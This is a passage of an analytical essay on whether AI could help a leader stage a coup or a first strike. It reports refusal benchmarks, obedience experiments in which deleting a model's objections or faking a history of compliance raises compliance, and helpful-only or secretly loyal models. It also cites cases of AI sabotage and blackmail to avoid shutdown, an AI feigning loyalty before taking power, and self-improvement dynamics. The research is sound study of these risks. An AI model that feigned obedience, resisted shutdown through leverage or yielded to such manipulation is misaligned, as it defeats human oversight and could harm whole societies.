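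Early government control would therefore remove much of the danger posed by company heads but shift some of it to presidents, ministers and generals. Fewer people would control powerful AI, but they would already command armed forces, so they would have less need to seize power before attacking a foreign rival. They could also use secrecy laws to keep critics away from the AI.

How much this matters depends on the country. Davidson sees a very high risk that a leader in China or Russia would use AI to remove the remaining checks on their power, because leaders there already start from a strong position. Weeks's findings suggest that a dictator who replaced powerful civilian insiders with AI might become more dangerous abroad as well as at home. Davidson thinks the many groups that share power in the United States, some of them committed to democracy, trade and allies, would probably stop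 the country from trying to dominate the world. But a president who no longer needed any of those groups could ignore their objections.

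## Would the AI carry out the order?

When robots replace soldiers, the soldiers can no longer refuse an order to attack, so the AI that receives the order may be the only remaining check. Davidson (2026), in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, imagines General Rennick, who commands a corps of uncrewed armored vehicles, drones and robots through one coordinating AI. Rennick tells the AI that foreign spies have compromised the civilian government and orders it to secure the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon, jam Congress's communications and disperse the crowds gathering to protest.

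The AI might obey, refuse, or warn Rennick that the plan would end in disaster. It might also pretend to serve him while he was useful and then keep the power for itself, in which case the attack would still happen but Rennick would not win.

### What the developers' rules require

Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. The January 2026 version compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should likewise refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, quotes this passage and describes the encouragement of conscientious objection as the document's most striking feature. Anthropic also counts a global takeover by a group of people using AI, possibly including its own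 employees, among the worst possible outcomes.

Anthropic wants Claude to refuse openly. Claude doesn't have to give its reasons, but it should make clear that it isn't helping, and it shouldn't secretly do the job badly. So Rennick would know at once that he needed another way to move his corps. A human officer who pretended to obey and then deliberately lost the orders might delay him longer.

Anthropic doesn't want Claude to defer automatically to its staff. However, it worries that its attempts to give Claude good values may fail, so it ranks ethics below what it calls broad safety, which includes not undermining people's legitimate efforts to correct the model or shut it down. Claude may therefore refuse an order, but it isn't supposed to resist if Anthropic legitimately retrains it afterwards. Retraining by a plotter would not be legitimate, but the AI would have to recognize that.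 Davidson lists the choice between submitting to retraining and preventing harm as one of his hard cases.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI says its models should not erode civic participation. That rule applies much more clearly to a coup at home than to an attack on a foreign rival.

Anthropic's rule on illegitimate power has a similar gap. Suppose an elected president orders an attack on another country's AI project. The order might be legal, and the president might sincerely see the attack as a defense against someone else's bid for power. Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to do anything that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when asked, which would seem to cover such an attack. But Homeland Security Newswire's *From Oversight to Coercion* reports that the American military used Claude to select bombing targets in Iran, and was still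 doing so a week after the Pentagon officially banned it. Either the rule against severe harm has exceptions for military work, or the military's version was following different instructions, or the model didn't apply the rule.

Even if an AI is told to refuse illegal orders, someone has to decide what is legal. In a variation on the Rennick story, the general produces a memorandum concluding that the deployment is lawful. It comes from the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the rest of the executive branch. The AI finds the reasoning unsound, but doesn't know that the head of the office is an associate of Rennick. The AI may be helping with a coup if it obeys, but if it refuses, it puts its own reading of the law above that of the proper legal authority, which would usually be right.

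Even a lawful order could make a first strike easier. Davidson imagines a fully automated American military in which thousands of officers each command a small part of the force. An AI then receives a lawful order to connect every part to a single terminal. The order involves no attack, but it would let whoever controls the terminal, whether its rightful holder or a thief, direct the whole military alone.

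Rules can also change. The blogger thezvi points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic doesn't specify who is in charge of changing the constitution or who must approve a change. An essay in Lawfare objects to treating Claude as a good person at all, because the real power belongs to the company that builds and configures the model and sells access to it. Such control is a serious weakness in any rule meant to restrain a company's own leaders.

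### How often public models refuse

Martorell and colleagues assembled 576 requests from people who wanted to shift power, such as someone seeking a license that a competitor held. They added 192 requests that shifted no power but that an assistant might decline for other reasons. They gave all 768 requests to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones.

The models refused only 3.1% of requests to gain power without taking it from anyone, and 14.5% of requests to reduce someone else's power with no gain for the user. They refused 23.6% of requests to take power from others. That is six percentage points more than the other two rates combined, which suggests that the models refuse power grabs partly for some reason beyond the user's gain and the target's loss. Refusals of power grabs also rose with the size of the target, from 13.8% for one person to 41.3% for a whole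 society.

So the models gave at least some help with nearly three-fifths of the attempts to take power from a society. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the requests specified no method and involved nothing harmful or illegal. A helpful answer might just recommend a better election campaign, and any substantial help counted as compliance. On the other hand, each user asked only once and didn't argue with a refusal. The researchers also switched off the models' ability to reason before answering, and in a preliminary check on eight models, reasoning made refusals less common on average.

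Average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35% across models, so a leader with a free choice could pick one that almost never refused. The nationality of the two sides mattered much less. Models from both countries were slightly more willing to help others take power from Americans than the reverse, but swapping the American and Chinese sides changed the raw refusal rates by less than two percentage points.

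Martorell and colleagues also rewrote the requests so that they came from an AI agent instead of a person. The models refused more often, especially when the requests shifted power. A leader whose chief AI had to recruit other companies' models might therefore meet more resistance than one who asked those models directly. The researchers note that this could also give AI agents a reason to pose as humans.

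In March 2026 the political scientist Andrew Hall put 138 scenarios, at six levels of difficulty, to five AI models for *The Dictatorship Eval*. He asked for things a dictator would need, including a mass surveillance system and a way to hide an AI's safety problems from inspectors. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, complied with half, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. Milder wording made all five models somewhat more compliant. When Hall spread his requests over several messages, Claude and GPT-5.4 still resisted, while DeepSeek complied every time.

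The result was very different at the hardest level, where Hall asked for routine programming work on software whose authoritarian purpose was obvious from the surrounding code. All five models did almost everything he asked. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database. Claude added record-keeping to a system that gave worse answers to a company's critics. Claude refused to improve a program for identifying and disrupting dissidents, but such refusals were very rare.

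Newer models seem to do better. Anthropic has adopted Hall's test. According to his newsletter, Free Systems, the company used it both to train and to evaluate Claude Opus 4.8, which improved on earlier models. A good score means less when a model has trained on the test, so Hall wants secret scenarios. *The Alignment Tax*, on the blog Live in the Future, lists results from July 2026 for 20 models on 103 scenarios set aside for testing. Claude Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 each resisted 91% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol 85% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 12%. Claude Fable 5 also resisted 22 of 24 attempts to lead it step by step into harmful programming work. The blog's reliability is doubtful, because it gives Llama 4 Maverick an overall score of zero but also reports that it refused every direct request. If the figures for Claude are right, though, developers can largely fix the weakness that Hall found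 in March.

A model may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* notes that this model mentions that possibility more often than its predecessors did. The same suspicion could also lead an AI to carry out a real order that it mistook for a harmless exercise.

### Orders in small steps

An attack consists of thousands of tasks, and most of them look like ordinary work. A leader could give the AI each task separately, or start with a minor request and ask for a little more each time.

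In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) tested this kind of gradual pressure. In Stanley Milgram's experiment, published in 1963, 65% of participants gave a stranger what they believed was the strongest available electric shock because a researcher told them to. Pihlakas and Dagohoy put 11 openly available models in the participants' place, with 12 buttons for increasingly severe shocks. Whenever a model refused, a scripted experimenter insisted that it continue. The trial ended if the model still refused after five such demands.

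In the plainest version of the experiment, the models gave the final shock in 65 of 330 trials, or about 20%. Three models accounted for 63 of those, and six never gave it. The models were much less obedient than the people Milgram tested, and the AI study's title is rather misleading about this. Still, the models reached button 7 on average before stopping, which means many of them did a good deal of apparent harm first.

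Changing the record of the conversation made the models more obedient. In one variation, the researchers deleted the models' comments from the history shown to them, leaving only whether they had pressed the button or refused. Final shocks rose to 105, and DeepSeek-V3 went from none to 18 in its 30 trials. In another, the researchers inserted a false button press on every other turn, as if the model had chosen it, and the total was 101. A threat to shut the model down made hardly any difference. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that models tend to continue whatever pattern they see in their recent actions, even when the situation has changed.

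The software accepted only answers in a fixed format. A model that refused often ignored the format, so the software discarded the refusal and prompted the model again, and it might then comply. Military software that repeated an order until it received a valid reply could likewise lead an AI to comply after refusing, without anyone having planned it.

A leader could exploit all of this by deleting an AI's objections or giving it a false history of obedience. But not every model has this weakness. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 didn't give the final shock in any of its 240 trials, however the researchers varied the conditions.

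### A version trained to obey

All of these tests used models that anyone could buy or download, but a leader who controls powerful AI may have a version that the public never sees. Hall himself thinks that the head of a leading AI company, or a powerful official, will always be able to get around a model's safeguards. Developers already have a use for *helpful-only* models, which lack the usual refusals, because testers need to know what a model could do if someone misused it.

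There are also legitimate reasons to want such a model outside the laboratory. In July 2026 someone used AI agents to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Live in the Future, the company tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators used the Chinese model GLM 5.2 instead. A defense ministry could reasonably cite this case when asking for AI that never refuses.

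Some people would argue that AI should generally do what elected governments ask, and Hall presents their case. A request to "streamline content moderation workflows" could be ordinary administration or the start of censorship, depending on facts the model doesn't have. A model that refused everything suspicious would be useless for much legitimate work, and the company that trained it would be overruling voters. Hall thinks this view is partly right, but that models should at least be able to recognize what they are helping to build.

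The usual reply to fears about a specially obedient version of the AI is that somebody has to make it. Removing a model's refusals requires access to the stored model, computing time and people who know how to do it. Those people can object, resign or talk to a journalist, and the training leaves records and a changed model that others can examine later. This is a good reply when a chief executive wants to keep the project secret and human staff do the work. It gets weaker as AI takes over research, and the executive might then even try to build a hidden loyalty into the model.

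The reply hardly applies to a head of state who openly orders an obedient military version of the AI, because there would be no secret to expose. A government can also change suppliers. Homeland Security Newswire reports that within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI made a deal to replace Anthropic.

An AI might refuse to help train an obedient successor. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse if the purpose is an illegitimate seizure of power. But the AI would probably receive the work as a series of routine programming tasks, which is how Hall got almost every request past the models he tested in March.

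### Would the AI warn against a ruinous attack?

Even an AI that would obey in the end might first talk the leader who controls it out of a disastrous plan. Dictators in particular could benefit from honest advice. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains that they usually choose subordinates for loyalty over talent, because generals good enough to win wars are also the best placed to stage a coup, and that this leads to bad decisions. An AI adviser would have no career to protect and no family the dictator could threaten. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should share its real assessment even when people don't want to hear it.

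Good advice could prevent many attacks that result from honest mistakes. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, the true chance of success was 60%, and each of four leaders would attack only if they estimated it at above 80%. Errors in their estimates created about an even chance that at least one would attack. If AI advisers halved those errors, that chance would fall to about 9%.

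This assumes that the advisers make independent mistakes. If all four leaders consulted the same model and it overestimated every attack's chance of success by 20 percentage points, the chance that at least one would attack would be about 94%, even with the smaller errors. Shared advice would be safer only if the model was unbiased or underestimated the chance of success.

Accurate advice also does nothing to restrain a leader whose aims are the problem. The leader who values a shared world at only 10 would attack at any chance of success above 10%, so an honest estimate of 60% would be a reason to go ahead. A fanatic who trusts in divine help might not believe a low estimate, and might well replace the adviser that gave it with one trained to agree.

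An AI may also warn against an order without refusing it. Pihlakas and Dagohoy found that models often expressed distress and pressed the button anyway, as Milgram's participants had. Hall saw Claude flag a "significant concern" about one piece of sinister software and then do the work. A leader who had already decided to attack could ignore such warnings.

### An AI with aims of its own

A leader who uses AI to seize power may make it easier for the AI to take that power instead. Davidson regards the two dangers as closely related because many of the same steps lead to both. To carry out a coup, the leader must give the AI control of weapons, communications and perhaps its own successors. Most people would oppose the coup, so the leader couldn't ask many of them to supervise the AI. If the AI were misaligned, it would have the weapons it needed to take power, and few people would be watching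 it.

The AI might not turn on the leader immediately. Foreign governments are used to dealing with human heads of state, so the AI might find it useful to leave one in place while it gained more power. To outsiders, and perhaps to the leader, this would look the same as obedience. By the time the leader found out, it would long have been too late for other people to help.

Gunitsky retells a fable by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem about a robot king, Murdas, who fears betrayal. Murdas has his ministers and family killed, then extends his mechanical body through the whole capital so that nobody is left to betray him. When he falls asleep, his dreams conspire against him. A ruler who replaces disloyal generals with AI has a similar problem, because the more capable the AI is, the more harm it could do if it were disloyal.

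Current models don't always do what their operators intend. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which leading models, working as autonomous agents, sabotaged code, assisted with fraud and coached whistleblowers. In experiments the year before, models from several companies blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. If a leader were planning an attack, an AI that coached a whistleblower might help prevent it, but the leader would still consider this a failure of control.

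These were case studies, so they provide little evidence of how often such things would happen in a real crisis. The evidence about stronger models is more worrying. The employees who spoke to Mills in November 2026 thought that their companies' best internal models might be impossible to control. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, though it attributed the change to its own increased uncertainty.

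Doubts about the AI's loyalty could deter some leaders from attacking. Suppose a leader thinks there is only a 75% chance that a victorious AI would hand over power, and regards losing power to the AI as no better than losing the war. Victory is then worth 75 instead of 100. The leader who values a shared world at 80 would never attack, even if success were certain. But the leader who values it at 10 would attack if the chance of success were above about 13%, instead of 10%. Distrust of the AI would therefore restrain leaders who were already fairly cautious, but have little effect on the one Herd fears.

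## Would self-improvement give the attacker a winning lead?

A leader whose AI obeys can still lose the war, because rivals will have capable AI too and, together, more soldiers, factories and computers than almost any attacker. Herd's answer is that whoever first sets an AI to improving itself, a process called recursive self-improvement, would pull so far ahead that the rivals' greater resources would no longer matter. In the earlier formula, p, the attacker's chance of winning, would then be close to 1.

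### How a small lead could grow

Self-improvement through software needs no new hardware. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) treat better AI as a larger and faster research workforce. Improved software can join that workforce almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

The AI workforce would be enormous from the beginning. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that a researcher's working day corresponds to about 500,000. If AI could do research as well as an expert at today's running costs, OpenAI would have the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

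The same head start gives a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. Suppose two projects follow the same path three months apart. If capability doubles every three months, the leader is twice as capable as the follower. If it doubles every two weeks, the same three months contain six and a half doublings, and the leader is about 90 times as capable. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind in this way, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

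Being "90 times as capable" is less of an advantage than it sounds, because most of these models measure how efficiently AI uses computers. A factor of 90 means running 90 times as many AI workers on the same machines. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, points out that this is a labor explosion, and that nobody has yet modeled an explosion of intelligence itself. New weapons also need laboratories, materials and tests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that thinking accounts for about 70% of research effort and physical work for the rest. On its formula, 90 times as much thinking with the same laboratories would multiply research effort by about 23, which would still be an extraordinary advantage if it lasted.

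### When progress speeds itself up

Whether the loop accelerates or fades depends on the *returns to research effort*, or r, which is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling software quality also doubles the workforce. If r is 1.4, doubling the effort brings 1.4 doublings of quality, so the workforce ends up 2.6 times as large and the next round goes faster. If r is 0.7, the workforce ends up only 1.6 times as large, and progress slows down.

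Chan and colleagues derive this from a standard equation in the economics of innovation. If A is software quality and E is research effort, then A grows at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ.

Here λ measures how much extra researchers help, given that some duplicate each other's work, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. On fixed hardware, fully automated research effort is proportional to A. The percentage growth rate is therefore proportional to A^(λ − β), which rises with A only if λ is greater than β. Since r is λ ÷ β, progress speeds up without more hardware only if r is above 1.

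In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three areas of AI research, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the areas, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, roughly the current pace, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

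At that point software quality would double about every two weeks. A three-month lead at that pace would make the leader's software 90 times better than a rival's. But because the leader would only just have reached that pace, a rival on the same path three months behind would have software roughly 10 to 15 times worse. The ratio would reach 90 a little over a month later if nothing had slowed the leader down. Someone who wanted to attack when their advantage was greatest would have to judge the timing correctly while the advantage was changing every week.

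The estimates of r are shaky. In two of the three areas, the 90% range includes values below 1, at which there would be no acceleration. Ho and Whitfill blame much of the disagreement among experts on flawed data and models. For example, they counted researchers by the names on published papers, which may miss people in neighboring fields. The data also come from years when companies were adding hardware rapidly, so some of the progress credited to better ideas may have come from bigger computers. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which would make the true r higher.

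*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether the self-improvement loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. By the paper's estimate, progress would keep accelerating by itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Between February 2025 and the spring of 2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and the company's engineers then reported that AI made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% a point, which is below the threshold.

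Even 9% per point is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains. In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A doubling over the same 16 points would be only about 4% per point. But the gain per point has been increasing, so an average over more than a year is a poor basis for predicting next year's gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but might soon be.

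### Computing power and other bottlenecks

The most important objection is that researchers need computers for experiments as well as for running AI. If a laboratory had 20 million AI researchers and the same number of chips as before, most of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) treats this as a question of whether thinking can replace experiments. If it can, a large enough AI workforce can make up for scarce hardware. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose hardware and labor start out equally important. If the elasticity is 2, a hundred times as many AI researchers would produce about 30 times as much research. If it is 0.5, they would produce slightly less than twice as much, and so would a million times as many.

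Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data rule out an intelligence explosion based on software alone if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. Small experiments sometimes mislead researchers about what will work at full scale, but researchers can already predict some results from very small ones, and AI may find ways to predict more.

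Work that only people can do is another obstacle. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that all have to be done, some of which AI cannot yet do. Reducing the computing AI needs to run helps only with the tasks it can already do, so AI has to become more capable to do the rest. AI may also improve only some parts of its own software. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing. Even if AI reduced the computing for one of them to zero, efficiency would only double and then stop improving. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind.

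Each round of improvement also takes time. In a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord retells, AI takes two years to double the speed of computers, the faster AI takes one year to double it again, then six months, and so on. After four years the speed is infinite. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time per round shrinks toward zero, however large each improvement is. He thinks this is highly unlikely in reality, though progress could still be faster than exponential for a while.

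How long each round of self-improvement takes matters to an attacker even if nobody expects infinite growth. Large training runs can take three months or more. If every round needed a three-month run, a rival three months behind would be one generation behind. Developers can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, and if they could complete a round in two weeks this way, the same rival would be six generations behind.

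### Growing in secret

In Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, the attacker doesn't necessarily start ahead. The hidden AI catches up by building robot factories that can copy themselves, underground or far from Earth if necessary.

A project that hides from everyone can use only the hardware it can hide. Suppose it has 1% of its rivals' computing power and equally good software. Even if the rivals make no progress, it needs nearly seven doublings to catch up, which takes two and a half years at 4.5 months per doubling. If the rivals also double every 4.5 months, it never catches up. If it somehow doubles every three months while they take 4.5, it needs five years.

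A small project's prospects are even worse. In the equation that makes an explosion possible, growth depends on the number of researchers, and a project with 1% of the computers can run only 1% as many AI researchers. Even if this slowed its progress only tenfold, because small teams duplicate less work, the first doubling would take nearly four years, while its rivals kept accelerating. The project could steal their discoveries, but it would then have the same software and still only 1% of the machines. Some software improvements also work much better on very large computers, so a small project would gain less from them.

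Herd's claim is therefore weak for a small group hiding from the world. It is much stronger for the holder of a leading project, who can hide what the AI has achieved without hiding the project itself. Everyone would know about the data centers, but outsiders might not know that the AI in them had begun to improve itself. Ho and Whitfill suggest that companies may focus on automating their own research before selling the results, in which case progress could accelerate before most of the world notices. Chan and colleagues also warn that much of the automation could happen out of sight. Such an attacker would start with as much hardware as any rival and a lead that the others underestimated.

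When readers objected that defenders would grow too, Herd replied that scrupulous holders would start later than ruthless ones. How much this delay matters depends on the speed of growth. If software doubles every 4.5 months, the hidden project can overcome a hundredfold disadvantage only if its rivals stand still for two and a half years, which is hard to imagine. If software doubles every two weeks, the project needs them to hesitate for only about three months, which is easy to imagine.

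However, scruples about attacking don't have to slow AI research. Companies improve their AI because they want customers and fear competitors, and governments that would never strike first still want strong defenses. A decent holder might be slow to build robot soldiers, but would probably have as many AI researchers as a ruthless one. Herd's reply therefore applies better to weapons than to self-improvement.

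### When both sides get stronger

If attackers and defenders improve equally quickly, the result depends on which side gains more from improving. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on software. In both models, growing investment by the two sides favors the attacker at first and the defender once investment is high enough.

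Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance, q, of finding any one of them. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which number 100 × q × (1 − q) on average. That is nine flaws if q is 10%, and 25 if both sides improve until q is 50%. At 99% there is only about one, and at 99.9% the chance that the attacker has even one usable flaw falls below 10%. The defender is therefore in more danger as both sides improve, until q reaches 50%, and in less danger after that.

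The result depends on both sides improving together. If the attacker could find 99% of the flaws and the defender only 50%, the attacker could use about half of them. A runaway lead for the attacker would therefore undo the advantage that heavy investment by both sides would normally give the defender.

Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defense to keep pace best in computer security, where AI can do most of the work on both sides, but they note that slow-moving organizations could still delay the defenders. Biology is less favorable to defenders. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. Since an attacker can choose the method, as Tyre pointed out, strong defenses in computer security alone would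 not be enough.

### The evidence of 2026

AI is doing a rapidly growing share of AI research. Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its models, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year, though people still supervised it. Claude has also become better at deciding what to do next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models released in 2025 made better choices than human researchers half of the time, and that Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

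The tasks left to people limit how much AI can speed up the work. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole job would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would go ten times as fast, so the last few tasks matter most. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude already writes code so fast that the people at Anthropic who review it have become the bottleneck.

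OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues read this as a sign that AI has become far more valuable in research. But chips running AI coders can't run experiments at the same time, so the increase does not remove the hardware bottleneck.

AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than self-improvement. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the speed-up starting in April 2024. This coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length, well before AI did much research by itself.

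A single developer can also gain a lead of several months within weeks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from a graph that Anthropic's best score on its version of the index rose by about eight points between February and April 2026, a gain that had previously taken about six months. Anthropic's rivals did not make the same gain at the same time.

Researchers disagree about how close Anthropic is to runaway self-improvement. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to speed up its staff about ten times more than it had so far to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that making staff about five times as fast would probably be enough. If Redwood is right, and the engineers who reported a fourfold gain are too, the company is close to doubling its overall progress.

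The gaps between developers are much less favorable to Herd's argument. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, four companies were within 25 points of each other in March 2026 on a leaderboard where people compare models' answers. The leaderboard uses a chess-style rating scale, on which a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of the time. The best closed model led the best model that anyone can download by only 3.3%, though that was up from 0.5% in August 2024. Downloadable models help defenders everywhere, but they give a would-be attacker the same free start.

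These comparisons cover only released models. The unreleased models that Mills's sources described may be much further ahead, and a company head or a government would use those in an attack.

On balance, the 2026 evidence suggests that many competitors are nearly equal for now, with a growing risk that one of them pulls far ahead. Data on research automation show that the self-improvement loop is getting stronger, but the small gaps between public models suggest that it has not yet given anyone a lasting lead.

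### What an attacker could do with a small lead

If progress stays near its current pace, with software doubling every 4.5 months, a three-month lead gives the leader an advantage of about 1.6 times. The leader would need a nine-month lead to match four equally strong rivals combined, and a decisive strategic advantage would require a good deal more than matching them.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how an AI project might come to rule the world if progress were much faster. A superintelligent AI could help it build an army very quickly, disarm every other military without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a similar AI. Forethought calls this speculative. Success would depend on how fast progress is, how long it continues, and whether the project can do without outside help. A private company would be the least likely to succeed, because its government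 could watch it and take it over by force. A government's project would face threats of war from other states, which might also cut off parts needed to make chips. In a slow race, governments would have more time to notice the danger and act. World conquest therefore depends on rapid self-improvement, even leaving nuclear retaliation aside.

Sabotaging one rival's project would require a much smaller lead. A leader with slightly better AI might find a flaw the rival had missed and use it to disable the rival's data centers for months. But the rival could rebuild, and others could catch up in the meantime, so the attacker would have to keep attacking or accept that the advantage was temporary.

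A coup at home may not require a lead in AI. An army of robots that obeys one person can seize a capital even if ten other countries have equally good robots, because none of those countries is defending the government there. The same is true if the army's AI is secretly loyal to one person. Only a plot that relied on sole access to the strongest AI would need one project to be far ahead of the others. Slow progress would make such a plot harder and give auditors more time to find hidden loyalties, but it would not stop a head of state from openly asking for obedient weapons and getting them. A ruler who took power this way would still face every other country's AI and armed forces, and a lead of a few months in slowly improving software would not be enough to defeat them.

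## What could nuclear-armed rivals do?

North Korea has a tiny economy and less than a tenth of the population of the United States, yet no American president could safely invade it, because it has nuclear weapons. Such weapons might also protect a country that had fallen far behind in AI, because its government could threaten to retaliate if a rival attacked. If the government feared that the rival's AI would soon make retaliation impossible, it could attack before that AI was finished.

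### Retaliating after an attack

An army once had to defeat its enemy's army before it could threaten the people behind it, but a country with nuclear missiles can destroy cities without first winning a battle. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers that RAND, a research organization, and the University of Pennsylvania commissioned. In one of them, James Fearon compares wars between great powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side could expect to win. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. Better AI would make a country stronger in battle, but that would not win it a nuclear conflict of this kind while the other side kept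 a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

To remove a rival's ability to retaliate, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its nuclear weapons at once, stop its leaders from sending the order to launch, or shoot down the missiles that survived. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued in the magazine Foreign Affairs and in an interview with 80,000 Hours that AI could help with all three but probably wouldn't make any of them reliable.

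Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can stay underwater for months in tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean, and seawater blocks radar. They are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who missed a single submarine would gain very little.

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which their crews hide in tunnels and move at night. AI is better suited to this search, because it can go through far more satellite images than human analysts can. But defenders have cheap countermeasures that don't require advanced AI, such as decoys and faster trucks.

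Cutting communications might only delay retaliation. The United States uses more than 150 systems to detect attacks and pass on orders, and some countries' command bunkers are about 700 meters underground. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the captain to retaliate if an attack has destroyed Britain. The Soviet Union had a system, known as Dead Hand, designed to retaliate automatically if the country's leaders were dead. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most uncertain part of the problem, since these networks almost certainly have flaws that outsiders can't assess. An attacker couldn't be sure a hack would work either, because testing it on the real network might look like the start of a war.

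Missile defense is even harder. American officials have discussed a system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

Suppose a country has 100 hidden missiles, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is only 37%. In the earlier example, a leader who valued a shared world at 10 and nuclear war at −100 would attack only if the chance of success was above 55%, so even that leader would hold back. If AI raised the chance for each missile to 99.9%, the chance of destroying them all would be about 90%. That would be more than enough for this leader, and just enough for the one who valued a shared world at 80. In reality the chances would not be independent, because a good decoy might save many missiles at once and a breakthrough in detection might expose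 them all.

### Could superintelligence disarm a nuclear power?

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage. According to Goldstein and Salib's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), he claims that it could find an opponent's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. A country with superintelligence could soon be the only nuclear power left, and could dictate terms to everyone else.

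Goldstein and Salib are unsure. Nuclear weapons are old, simple technology, and nobody can hack them directly because they are not connected to a network. Physics also limits how much a sensor can detect through churning seawater. They think the most common mistake is to underrate what AI could change, and the second most common is to imagine an AI that can do anything.

Fearon objects to the same habit. An AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders would certainly defeat its nuclear forces, but nuclear weapons might not be among the country's five biggest problems by then. He prefers to ask what AI could not do. It could not predict which plan a general would choose by tossing a coin in private. It also could not rehearse a disarming strike, which would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, so it would have little basis for estimating the chance of success. A leader who ordered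 the strike would be risking the country on an estimate that nobody had been able to test.

Edward Geist of RAND goes further and argues that no computer could solve some of the tracking problems involved. AI might even make hiding easier. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his idea that AI could preserve deterrence by acting as a "fog of war machine" that improves deception.

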